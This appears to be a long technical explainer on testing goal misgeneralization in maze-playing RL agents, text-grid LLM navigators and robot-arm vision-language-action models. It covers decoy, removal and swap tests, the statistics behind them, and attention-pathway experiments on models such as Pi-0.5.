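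Language models can have directional preferences. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that in grids that were mostly hidden at first, an early bias to "go up" led to routes that were far from optimal, whereas committing to left or right led to compact ones. Running one such grid in all four orientations would help explain this bias. If the model starts with "up" every time, it prefers that action, but if its first move turns with the grid, it is responding to something in the layout, such as the direction of the goal.

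An apparent preference for moving up could still be a preference for the word "up". *MaRiO* (Redmond, Tito Cruz et al., 2026) reports a related problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints. On questions about movement and navigation, open-source models often scored near or above chance without any images, which suggests that they favoured certain answers regardless of the scene. In a grid, experimenters could swap the names "up" and "down" and explain the swap in the prompt. A model that prefers the direction would then choose "down", while one that prefers the word would still choose "up" and move down. The model should also be able to reach a goal in an adjacent cell, to show that it can use the new names.

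## Decoy objects

Mirroring a level moves the coin with all its features, so an agent that passes the test may still be seeking only one of those features, such as the yellow color or the round shape. Decoys can help show which feature the agent seeks. A decoy is an object that earns no reward but shares some features with the rewarded object or stands in its usual place.

### Conflict tests, removal tests and added decoys

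Suppose an agent has learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Researchers can change the objects in three ways:

- In a conflict test, they split the line's features between two objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line.
- In a removal test, they take the line away and put nothing in its place.
- In an added-decoy test, they leave the yellow line where it is and add another object, such as a yellow gem.

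| What the agent seeks | Conflict: yellow gem and red line | Removal: no object | Added decoy: yellow line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything yellow | the gem | no target | either |
| Any line | the red line | no target | the yellow line |
| Only yellow lines | no target | no target | the yellow line |
| Any object | either | no target | either |
| The line's usual place, if it had one | that place | that place | that place |

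In a conflict test, the agent chooses between two objects it never saw in training, so the one it picks may be only slightly more attractive to it than the other. Whether the choice is correct also depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues count choosing the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

Removing the object is a good way to reveal that an agent seeks a location. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), for example, the robot arm grasps at the air where the missing object usually stood. If an agent wanders instead, testers can check its competence by putting the object back and seeing whether the agent still reaches it.

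*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a removal test on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the object named in the instruction was missing, most of the models correctly refrained from grasping in only about 10 to 15 per cent of trials. A model called Pi-0.5 did so in at most about 40 per cent, and the paper's own system in about 95 per cent. In the other trials, the arm may have been reaching for the missing object's usual place or for any object within reach, and the rates don't distinguish between these. If every training demonstration ended in a grasp, the models may also never have learned to do nothing.

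When researchers add a decoy, the task still has a right answer, so they can compare the agent's success with and without the decoy. A drop in success doesn't prove that the decoy attracted the agent, because extra objects also make a scene harder to interpret and move through. In the same paper, the success of earlier models fell below 10 per cent as the number of decoys rose. Such failures may resemble those in *TAG* (2026), where the arm in cluttered scenes often made a plausible grasp that landed slightly off the target or on the wrong object. Of these two errors, only grasping the wrong object suggests that a decoy attracted the arm, and even then the agent may have mistaken the decoy for the target.

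*TAG* steers the robot by comparing the movement the policy predicts from the camera image with the movement it predicts when the object is erased from the image. The same comparison could test whether the object guides the arm. If erasing the object hardly changes the predicted movement, the object isn't guiding the arm.

### Position and distance

An agent may choose between objects by where they are, so the test has to vary their positions. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), decoys that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use did limited harm to robots' performance. But when a decoy stood in the target's familiar position, success collapsed across the models, and the gripper touched only the decoy far more often. Experimenters who put a red decoy only in that position might have wrongly concluded that the robots were drawn to red.

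Distance could also explain the agent's choice. An agent that goes to whichever object is nearest will look like a gem-seeker if the gem is always closer. When both objects are placed at random, such an agent goes to each about half the time, so a strong preference for one rules out this explanation.

As in the cheese mazes, a high average can hide an effect of distance. If the gem is closer in half the runs and the line is closer in the other half, an agent that takes the gem every time it is closer and 78 per cent of the time when it is farther away will take it in 89 per cent of runs overall. Placing both objects the same number of steps from the agent would remove the effect.

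A decoy shouldn't make the task impossible. *Distracted Robot* (2025) places decoys at random, but far enough from the target that the arm can still grasp it, and lets them hide at most half of the target from the robot's default viewpoint. It also leaves out objects that would make the instruction ambiguous. It counts any contact with a decoy as a collision, so it doesn't distinguish an arm that brushes past a cup from one that reaches for it. *LIBERO-VPro* sorts trials by whether the gripper touched the target, the decoy, both or neither, which gives better evidence of which object the arm was seeking.

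### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues ran a conflict test in a second version of their mouse maze. The reward was a yellow diagonal line, which lay at a random spot in each training maze, so the agent couldn't do well by learning a position. In the test mazes, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random spots.

The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting those in which the only way to the gem was through the red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. If the runs were independent, the agent's true rate was probably between 82 and 94 per cent. An agent that simply went to the nearest object would reach the gem far less often.

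The two objects differed in more than colour and shape, so the agent's choices may not mean that it prefers colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined these other differences in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made a line disappear completely about half the time, and a gem only about 20 per cent of the time. The agent therefore could not have seen the red line in many of the test mazes.

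A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40 per cent of mazes, only the gem in 40 per cent, only the line in 10 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. An agent that seeks both equally, goes to whichever it can see, and otherwise finds one by chance would end at the gem in 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 per cent of mazes. Visibility alone therefore doesn't explain the 89 per cent figure, but it does make 50 per cent the wrong baseline.

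The exclusion rule may also have favoured the gem. In a maze without loops, one object can block the only route to the other. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, but they don't mention leaving out runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. In those runs, even an agent that sought the red line would have had to go through the gem first.

The objects did not cleanly separate colour from shape, because the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

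### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these problems. It was always 5 by 5 cells, with each cell large enough in the image for the agent to see the objects' shapes. It had no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and made either object end the episode. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

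The main experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes to see which object it reached first.

The competence check was the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so an agent with a complete preference for one object would be expected to reach it first in about 80 per cent of runs.

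Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several equally competent agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer do the task competently.

A preference for colour over shape can't explain this, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how the agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this:

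| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |

An agent trained to reach a yellow line can find it using the red channel, the green channel or both, and training rewards all three equally. Suppose the agent uses only the green channel. If it must choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it detects only the gem and goes there, which looks like a preference for colour. If the choice is between a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both, and the line looks exactly as it did in training. If the agent goes to the line, that looks like a preference for shape, although it has followed the same rule both times.

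On the original textured backgrounds, the red line didn't split the agents as the green line did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textures were the cause, because they are not equally bright in the three color channels. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more similar. When they put a red line against a green line, about equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if the agents used both channels.

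An agent's choice between the red and green lines also helped predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation among agents (R² = 0.56). This is good evidence that the channel matters, but 44 per cent of the variation remains unexplained.

One result goes against the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical to it, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

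Avoidance may partly explain these agents' choices. Some of them reached a red line before a green or blue one in more than 80 per cent of runs, so they met the other line less often than they would have by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may take green and blue lines for walls. The agents might also avoid yellow lines because yellow contains green, though nobody has tested this. In any conflict test, an agent may end at one object because it is avoiding the other.

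### What one trained agent can show

The 102 runs of the original test help estimate how often one agent chooses the gem. They provide little evidence about what another agent would choose after the same training with a different seed. To find that out, researchers have to train more agents, because running the same agent even 10,000 times wouldn't help.

Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, but a test of only a handful of agents can miss a sizeable minority that behaves differently. Even if ten out of ten agents prefer the gem, about a quarter of all agents trained the same way could still not prefer it.

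Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A sample of ten agents would include one like it about 2 per cent of the time. Testing one agent can show that it goes to the gem, but a claim that this kind of training produces agents that go to the gem needs many agents and should come with the share that did something else.

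The choice of objects also matters. Brown and Young had agents choose between pairs of coloured shapes, and shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Each object in their mazes was 16 by 16 pixels, whereas an object in the original gem-and-line maze was often only one to four coloured pixels. This difference in size may partly explain the different result, since an agent can hardly rely on shapes it can't distinguish.

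Even within Brown and Young's experiment, agents differed in whether they favoured shape or colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any colour. Each agent had only one seed, so a difference between two particular agents could be partly luck, but the general patterns are based on many agents.

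Some agents that trained on one object and then on another were still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage. A decoy can therefore attract an agent because of something it learned long before its latest training, so anyone choosing decoys needs to know the agent's whole training history.

Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. This is worth copying because an agent that reaches the gem three times and the line twice in 100 runs has chosen the gem in 60 per cent of the runs where it reached an object, but has mostly failed to pursue either.

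### Keys and chests

In the gem-and-line maze, the agent could be drawn to a feature that merely came with the reward. Langosco and colleagues also tested an object that the agent needed to get the reward. In their maze of keys and chests, the agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key. Opening a chest uses up the key and is the only way to earn a reward.

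Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting all the keys was a good policy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered the value of its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

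They give no count of how often this happened, and other descriptions fit. An agent might want to open chests but not know how many keys are enough, because there were never too many in training. It would then collect spare keys in order to open chests. To test whether the mouse wants the keys themselves, experimenters could give it enough keys for every chest and then offer it a choice between another key and a chest at the same distance. They could also remove the chests and see whether the mouse still collects keys.

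The game displays the keys the mouse is carrying in the top right corner of the image. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened. The pictures are accidental decoys, since they look like keys but can't open anything. This behaviour suggests that the agent is attracted to keys themselves, because an agent that seeks keys only to open chests would have little reason to chase the pictures, unless it mistook them for keys it didn't yet have.

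Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a version of this game and found it difficult to define the unintended goal, so they settled on measuring the average number of keys the mouse carried. Their test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests too much interest in keys. But this number rises both when the mouse collects more keys and when it fails to use them. A mouse that picks up three keys and opens nothing ends with three, while one that picks up five and opens three chests ends with two. Counting keys collected and chests opened separately would distinguish the two behaviors.

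### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a useless key attracts the language model GPT-OSS-20B, using text grids like those they mirrored and rotated. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could use keys.

They then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent. About 97 per cent of its moves followed a shortest route to the goal. Of the rest, 75 per cent went towards the key, which is about 2 per cent of all moves.

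Neither figure has a baseline. In a small grid, wrong moves may often lead towards the key's cell whether or not a key is there. Running the model on the same grids without the key would show how often it visits that cell and makes wrong moves towards it anyway, and therefore how much the key increases each figure.

A third set of grids had such a control. Each grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and was paired with an otherwise identical grid without the key.

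| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Share of moves that were optimal | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

If the model were equally likely to take either route, the chance of it picking up the key this often in 100 runs would be less than one in a thousand. But the model may tend to start in one direction. The control could have measured this, but Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same route when the key was absent. If it did so in 60 per cent of runs, the key's effect would be about 7 percentage points rather than 17.

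They also conclude that the key slightly lowered success, but the difference was 4 points, which chance could easily produce with about 100 runs of each kind.

The other evidence is that paired runs with and without the key overlapped only moderately. On average, both runs visited 65.6 per cent of the squares that either visited. This figure also needs a baseline. The model's moves are partly random and there were two good routes, so two runs on the same grid without a key might differ just as much.

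If the attraction is real, the model may have a second goal of getting the key, it may be distracted by the key, or it may be acting on a sensible reading of its instructions. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the stated task conflicts with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Such a conflict would be a distraction, or at most a weak second goal.

The prompt could also explain the pickups. Even in grids with no door, it describes how keys and doors work and states that the model must have the key before it can open a door. It also instructs the model to take the fewest possible steps, but when two routes are equally short, taking the one with the key adds no steps. The 67.3 per cent is therefore compatible with a model that seeks only the goal and picks up a key just in case. The pickups in the grids with a single best route are harder to explain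 this way if they involved a detour.

Changing the prompt would help separate these explanations. Experimenters could include or omit the rules about keys, and call the object either a key or something without a key's associations, such as a pebble. If the attraction disappears when the rules do, the model was following the prompt. If a key without rules attracts it more than a pebble without rules, associations from training are the more likely cause. If the pebble attracts it just as much, the model may be drawn to any unusual symbol in the grid.

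Varying the length of the detour would show how strong the attraction is. A model that has the key as a goal of its own should go straight to it and keep fetching it even when the detour takes several extra steps. A distracted model would take a step or two towards the key and then turn back. Arghal and colleagues note that the key led to wrong moves even when the model didn't end up collecting it, which hints at some of this.

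## Robot arms that reach for where an object used to be

Researchers train vision-language-action models mainly by imitation. A demonstration records the camera images, the written instruction and the movements that completed a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements. Imitation uses no reward, so the definition of goal misgeneralization that fits CoinRun doesn't strictly apply. But we can still ask whether an arm trained with the ketchup always in one place reaches for the ketchup or for that place.

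Many of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A typical task in the Object suite is to pick up the ketchup and put it in a basket. According to *LIBERO-PRO*, the standard evaluation reuses the training tasks and moves the objects so little that people can hardly see the difference.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ambiguity using conditional entropy, H(T | x), which measures how uncertain the task T remains once x is known. In the LIBERO demonstrations, H(T | instruction) is close to zero. H(T | scene) is also close to zero, except in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. A policy can therefore choose the right movement by finding the named object, by reading the instruction without looking for the object, or,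 outside the Goal suite, by recognising the scene.

The training method does little to favour the first of these. Pi-0.5, one of the models they studied, learns by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a movement step by step. The prediction that fits the demonstrations best is an average:

v* = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ]

Here a is the demonstrated movement, a₀ the noise, aₜ the mixture of the two at stage t, s the scene and ℓ the instruction. If the instruction nearly determines the movement, leaving out s hardly changes the average. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much either. When Chen and colleagues used between 25 and 100 per cent of the original data, success after positions were swapped or the task was changed stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in familiar scenes.

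### From over 90 per cent to near zero

*LIBERO-PRO* reports tests of three models, OpenVLA, Pi-0 and Pi-0.5, that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on standard LIBERO. Success fell to near zero when the testers moved the objects or changed the task. The main exception was Pi-0.5, which still succeeded in 38 per cent of runs on the Goal suite with the objects moved, where the other two always failed. OpenVLA and Pi-0 stopped succeeding when the target was about 0.2 units from its training position, and Pi-0.5 when it was about 0.4 units away.

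In the examples, the arm moves towards where the object used to be. It grasps at the air when the target is gone, and it picks up alphabet soup that stands where the salad dressing belongs. It makes almost the same movements when the instruction is a string of random letters. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes all this to memorised action sequences and layouts.

The success rates are weak evidence for that explanation. To succeed, an arm has to find the object, grip it, carry it and put it down, and failing at any of these steps gives the same score of zero. The examples show that the arm can return to the old place, but not how often it does or why. It might recognise the scene and carry out the usual task there, or the words "salad dressing" might be enough to send it to where the salad dressing used to stand. The example with random letters counts against the second possibility, at least for the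 model tested there.

### Two tests and three explanations

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a pair of tests to separate these explanations and ran them on six models, using five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded. If the nearest object was the one named in the instruction, they counted it as a reach. An arm that goes to the right bottle and then drops it has still made a reach, and the reach is what matters for working out what the arm was seeking.

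Crediting each reach to the nearest object could give a wrong result if the gripper closed in empty space. In the larger evaluations, however, the gripper was typically about 2 centimetres from the object's centre, and it was more than 15 centimetres away in only 71 of 30,147 reaches.

The first test, taken from *LIBERO-PRO*, swaps the requested object with another and keeps the instruction the same. If the arm still reaches for the old place, it isn't seeking the requested object. But this test can't show whether the arm chooses that place because of the scene or the instruction, since either could lead it there.

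The second test keeps a training scene unchanged but asks for a different object in it. Suppose the scene comes from the task of fetching soup, which stands at place A. The scene also contains orange juice at place C, but in the demonstrations of fetching juice, the juice stood at place B. If the instruction asks for the juice, each explanation predicts that the arm will reach for a different place.

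| What selects the destination | Swap: asks for the soup, now at C | New request: asks for the juice, at C | Models that mostly fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | A | A | OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA |
| The instruction, through the object's training place | A | B | Pi-0, Pi-0-FAST, Pi-0.5 |
| The object's position in the image | C | C | none |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. In maze terms, both look like location goals, but they differ in the cue that selects the location.

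The next table shows how often the gripper first closed at the locations listed. The remaining first closes were elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA each had 100 episodes per test, and the other models had 200.

| Model | Swap: moved object | Swap: its training place | New request: place of the scene's task | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
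| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| Pi-0-FAST | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| Pi-0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| Pi-0.5 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first five models look almost identical under the swap, but the new request splits them into two groups. Pi-0.5 took both shortcuts, usually going to where the requested object had been in training, but in 36 episodes going to the place used in the scene's own task.

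Pi-0.5 reached the requested object in 21 per cent of the swaps but only 1 per cent of the new requests. This may be partly because a new request gives the arm two familiar places to reach for instead of the object, while a swap gives it only one. The new request therefore better shows which shortcut a model takes, but the swap is more likely to reveal any ability to find the object.

### When the new place is familiar too

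Some of Pi-0.5's 42 reaches are not clear evidence that it found the object. In the Object suite's demonstrations, the target was always in one of two places, depending on the task. In two of the five tasks, barbecue sauce and butter, the swap happened to put the requested object in the other place. An arm that went there because the target was there in other tasks would have closed on the right object by accident.

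Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a stricter count that leaves out reaches in those two tasks, which lowers the total from 42 to 28. They later repeated the episodes as a baseline for another experiment and got 43 reaches, or 29 on the stricter count.

The stricter count is still out of all 200 episodes, although only the 120 in the other three tasks could contribute to it. Pi-0.5 made a reach in 23 per cent of those 120 episodes, compared with 18 per cent of the 80 in the two excluded tasks, so it was no less successful where a familiar place could not have helped. In the three remaining tasks, it never closed its gripper at the other training place, which suggests that most of the 14 excluded reaches were probably genuine. Excluding them was still right, because nobody could have known this before looking at the results.

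### How far the object moved

Zhang and colleagues also moved three objects from the Goal suite (a bowl, a wine bottle and some cream cheese) to six new positions each, this time leaving the training place empty. Pi-0.5 reached the object in 100 per cent of episodes when the new position was less than 20 centimetres from the training place, 55 per cent at 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 per cent beyond that.

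The decline was less smooth than these averages suggest. The arm reached the bowl in only 2 of 10 episodes when it was 22.5 centimetres from its training place, but in all 10 when it was 26.5 centimetres away. Pi-0.5 reached the wine bottle in 7 of 10 episodes at one position and in none at another, though both were 41.5 centimetres from the bottle's training place. The direction of the move evidently matters as well as the distance. The three distance groups also contain different mixtures of objects, and the nearest group has no bowl.

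The results for the bowl at 22.5 centimetres also show that the first close doesn't always indicate where the arm would end up with more time. Pi-0.5 first closed on the bowl in only 2 of 10 episodes but completed the task in 5, so in at least three episodes it closed somewhere else first and then corrected itself.

Comparing these results with the swaps in the Object suite would be a misleading way to test whether it matters that another object stands at the training place, because the objects and scenes differ. Zhang and colleagues also moved objects from the Object suite to new positions without a swap, which allows a better comparison. With the soup about 17 centimetres from its training place, Pi-0.5 reached it in 9 of 10 episodes. In the swap, with the soup 18 centimetres away and another object in its old place, Pi-0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50.

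At 20 to 30 centimetres, the difference almost disappears. Pi-0.5 reached the target in 11 per cent of episodes without a swap and 9 per cent with one, excluding swaps to a familiar place. An object at the training place may matter mainly when the target is close by. The evidence is thin, since it includes only one swap of less than 20 centimetres and the directions of the moves weren't matched.

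A high reach rate at short distances doesn't show that an agent seeks the object. Pi-0 never reached the moved object in the five-task swap test. When the object's training place was left empty, it reached 42.5 per cent of Goal objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved farther. It may have gone towards the old place and then grasped whatever was nearby.

Chen and colleagues found this behaviour in Pi-0.5. The arm could follow a target shifted by 10 centimetres, so it wasn't just repeating a stored movement. But in all nine runs where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm followed the object in the target's usual slot instead of the one named in the instruction. These results fit a goal of going to the usual area and taking the object there better than a goal of reaching fixed coordinates.

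To test that description, experimenters could leave the training place empty and put the requested object on one side of it and a different object at the same distance on the other. An arm that takes whatever is near would pick each object about half the time, or always favour one side. An arm that recognises the requested object would keep picking it when experimenters swapped the two.

### Cutting two pathways in the network

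An arm that reaches for the old place may have failed to locate the object. It may also have located the object but not used that location to guide its movements, or located it but been drawn more strongly to the old place. All three produce the same movement, so Zhang and colleagues examined the network.

Pi-0.5 turns each small patch of a camera image, and each word or part of a word in the instruction, into a token. Other tokens represent the planned movements. Each token takes in information from others through a mechanism called attention, which gives some of them more weight. In Pi-0.5, the tokens for the requested object's name gave the moved object about 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the image. In four of the other models, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5.

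The network thus seems to link the name to the object's new position. But attention can't show that the arm's movements depend on this link, just as the saliency maps in Breakout couldn't show where the agent aimed. To find out, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention along two pathways, one at a time:

- In the grounding pathway, the image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the movement tokens then take it in from the image.
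- In the direct pathway, the movement tokens take in information straight from the instruction.

Cutting the grounding pathway would leave the number of reaches unchanged if the object's position in the image had no influence on the arm, and would increase it if the direct pathway drew the arm to the old place. The table gives the results of 200 swap episodes for each condition, with reaches counted by the stricter method. That method leaves out two tasks that are included in the completed tasks, so completed tasks can outnumber reaches.

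| Pathway cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The object's position in the image did influence the arm, but the direct pathway often outweighed it. In the original scenes, both pathways lead to the same place, so cutting the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

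Blocking attention could also have damaged the network, which would make the fall from 29 reaches to 0 uninformative, so the original scenes serve as a check on competence. In a second run, with the grounding pathway cut, the arm could still move to an object and close on it. It reached the object in 213 of 250 original-scene episodes, and most of the misses came from one task.

Pi-0 gave a different result. It went back to the old place almost every time, as Pi-0.5 often did, but on the stricter count neither cut produced any reaches in the main run. Its name tokens attended no more to the moved object than to the rest of the image. Pi-0 may never have located the object, whereas Pi-0.5 located it but often went elsewhere.

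Another experiment gave the movement tokens a different instruction from the one the image tokens received. In the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues let the direct pathway carry a request for a second object. The arm closed at that object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, but never when the direct pathway carried the original request or nothing. In the soup task, the second request didn't similarly draw the arm to the second object's training place, but it did weaken the arm's tendency to go to the soup's old place. The direct pathway can therefore carry a remembered place, but the strength of the effect depends on the task.

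### What the cuts leave open

With the direct pathway cut, Pi-0.5 still closed its gripper at the training place in 61 of 200 episodes, so something else must have caused it to go there. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cause could be the image itself, or information from the instruction that has passed into the image tokens.

In Pi-0.5, the direct pathway carries image information as well as language, because the instruction tokens have taken in information from the image. The pathways also can't be divided neatly by word. When only the object's name was blocked in the direct pathway, the arm made 30 reaches, practically the same as with nothing blocked, probably because the other words' tokens had already taken in information from the name.

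The experiment therefore shows that two parts of the instruction's influence have opposing effects after a swap. It doesn't show that separate parts of the network store places and recognise objects. It covers only two models, in simulation, and tests the pathway cuts on five tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then used the cuts to correct the arm's movements without retraining. Their method strengthens the effect of the grounding pathway and removes the effect of the direct pathway. In swaps across all ten Object tasks, it raised Pi-0.5's reach rate from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and its success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. They tuned the method on some of the same tasks and start positions, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent on episodes where neither the task nor the start position had been used for tuning.

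This also checks competence. The unmodified policy never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, but the corrected one reached it in 46 and completed the task in 41, so the earlier failures weren't due to a lack of skill. But the corrected policy never reached the barbecue sauce in 50 swaps, and the network's attention didn't single it out by name, so the tests can't show whether the arm seeks the sauce's old place or seeks the sauce but can't find it.

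### Evidence that the scene matters more

Other experiments suggest that Pi-0.5 relies heavily on the scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models on standard LIBERO without instructions. Pi-0.5 still completed 51.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 96.9 per cent with instructions.

| Suite | Pi-0.5 with an instruction | Pi-0.5 without one |
|---|---|---|
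| Spatial | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | 92.4% | 71.6% |

The low figure for the Goal suite is consistent with agents using the scene to identify the task, because every task in that suite has the same scene.

Fang and colleagues also gave the models new but feasible requests in familiar scenes. On average, Pi-0.5's gripper touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of episodes and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6 per cent. An arm can touch both objects in one episode, so this measure doesn't show which one it went to first.

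In one test suite, removing the original task's object raised the share of episodes in which Pi-0.5 touched the requested object from 39.3 to 68.5 per cent. If the arm had been drawn only to a fixed place, removing the object there should have made little difference. The original object itself seems to attract the arm, although removing it also leaves fewer things to grasp by mistake.

These results appear to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, where Pi-0.5 mostly reached for the place associated with the instruction in training. This may be because Zhang and colleagues used instructions from training, each with its own place, while many of the requests from Fang and colleagues were rare or absent in the demonstrations, and some were for objects that had previously been only background. If an instruction has no associated place, the arm may do what it usually does in the scene.

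Experimenters could test that explanation by requesting two equally easy-to-reach objects in one scene, one with an instruction from training and one with an instruction the model has never practised. If the explanation is right, the arm will respond to the trained instruction by going to where that object was during training, but respond to the new one by carrying out the scene's usual task.

Results from another set of tasks, VLABench, also suggest that the arm relies more on the scene than on the instruction. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested Pi-0.5 on the task of putting a named fruit on a plate. When they changed the name to that of another fruit in the scene, the arm went for the original fruit in 10 of 10 episodes. When they kept the name but swapped the positions of the fruit and another object, the arm grasped the right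 fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes.

Both tests are needed because an arm could fail one and pass the other. An arm that always seeks pears would ignore a changed word in the instruction but follow the pear to its new position. An arm that goes to the place where it remembers the named object would respond to the changed word but fail the swap. Failing both tests suggests that the scene determines which place the arm reaches for, which is how Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret the results.

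The second figure, 3 in 18, is uncertain, however. The researchers counted only grasps, so an arm that reached the right fruit but failed to pick it up didn't count, and they describe the figure as a lower limit. With only 18 episodes, the true rate of grasping could be from about 4 to 41 per cent. VLABench's demonstrations also vary the objects and requests from scene to scene, which makes it harder to tell which features of a scene the arm associates with a place.

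Chen and colleagues found evidence for both kinds of shortcut. They ran Pi-0.5 in 381 altered LIBERO episodes and compared its movements with those it had learned. In 69 per cent of episodes, it followed a familiar behaviour, usually that of the scene's original task but sometimes that of a different one. In 27 per cent, it did what the change required or came close, and in the remaining 4 per cent its behaviour was incoherent. A second person labelled 117 of the episodes, and the two sets of labels agreed well on which behaviour was familiar (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

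The arm performed familiar behaviours from other tasks mostly in the Goal suite, while in the Long suite it usually kept to the original task. This makes sense if the policy uses whichever cue identified the task in training. A claim such as "Pi-0.5 takes the instruction shortcut" should therefore name the suite and the kind of request.

### Demonstrations that break the tie

If the policy takes shortcuts because several explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, it should help to add demonstrations for which those explanations predict different movements. Chen and colleagues made such demonstrations by mirroring or shifting LIBERO scenes while keeping the instruction. They transformed the arm's path in the same way, replayed it in the new scene and kept the attempts that succeeded. The same instruction then required different movements in different scenes, so the policy could no longer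 determine the right movement from the instruction alone.

Their first attempt, which mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, failed because it left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the camera image. The policy had to imitate two different movements for scenes that looked much the same, and its success in the ordinary scenes fell from 94 to 24 per cent. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, made the scenes easier to tell apart and solved the problem.

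Pi-0.5's average success after a swap rose from 36 to 59 per cent with the improved demonstrations and a training method that paired each scene with its counterpart. On a real robot arm, successes at positions absent from training rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts. Each model was trained on the same number of demonstrations.

This supports the view that narrow demonstrations cause much of the problem, but it doesn't yet show that the retrained arm seeks the object. The arm could be blending learned movements, as the rats trained with four pool positions might have done. Experimenters could test this by putting the object well outside the area the demonstrations covered and placing a different object at the nearest trained position.

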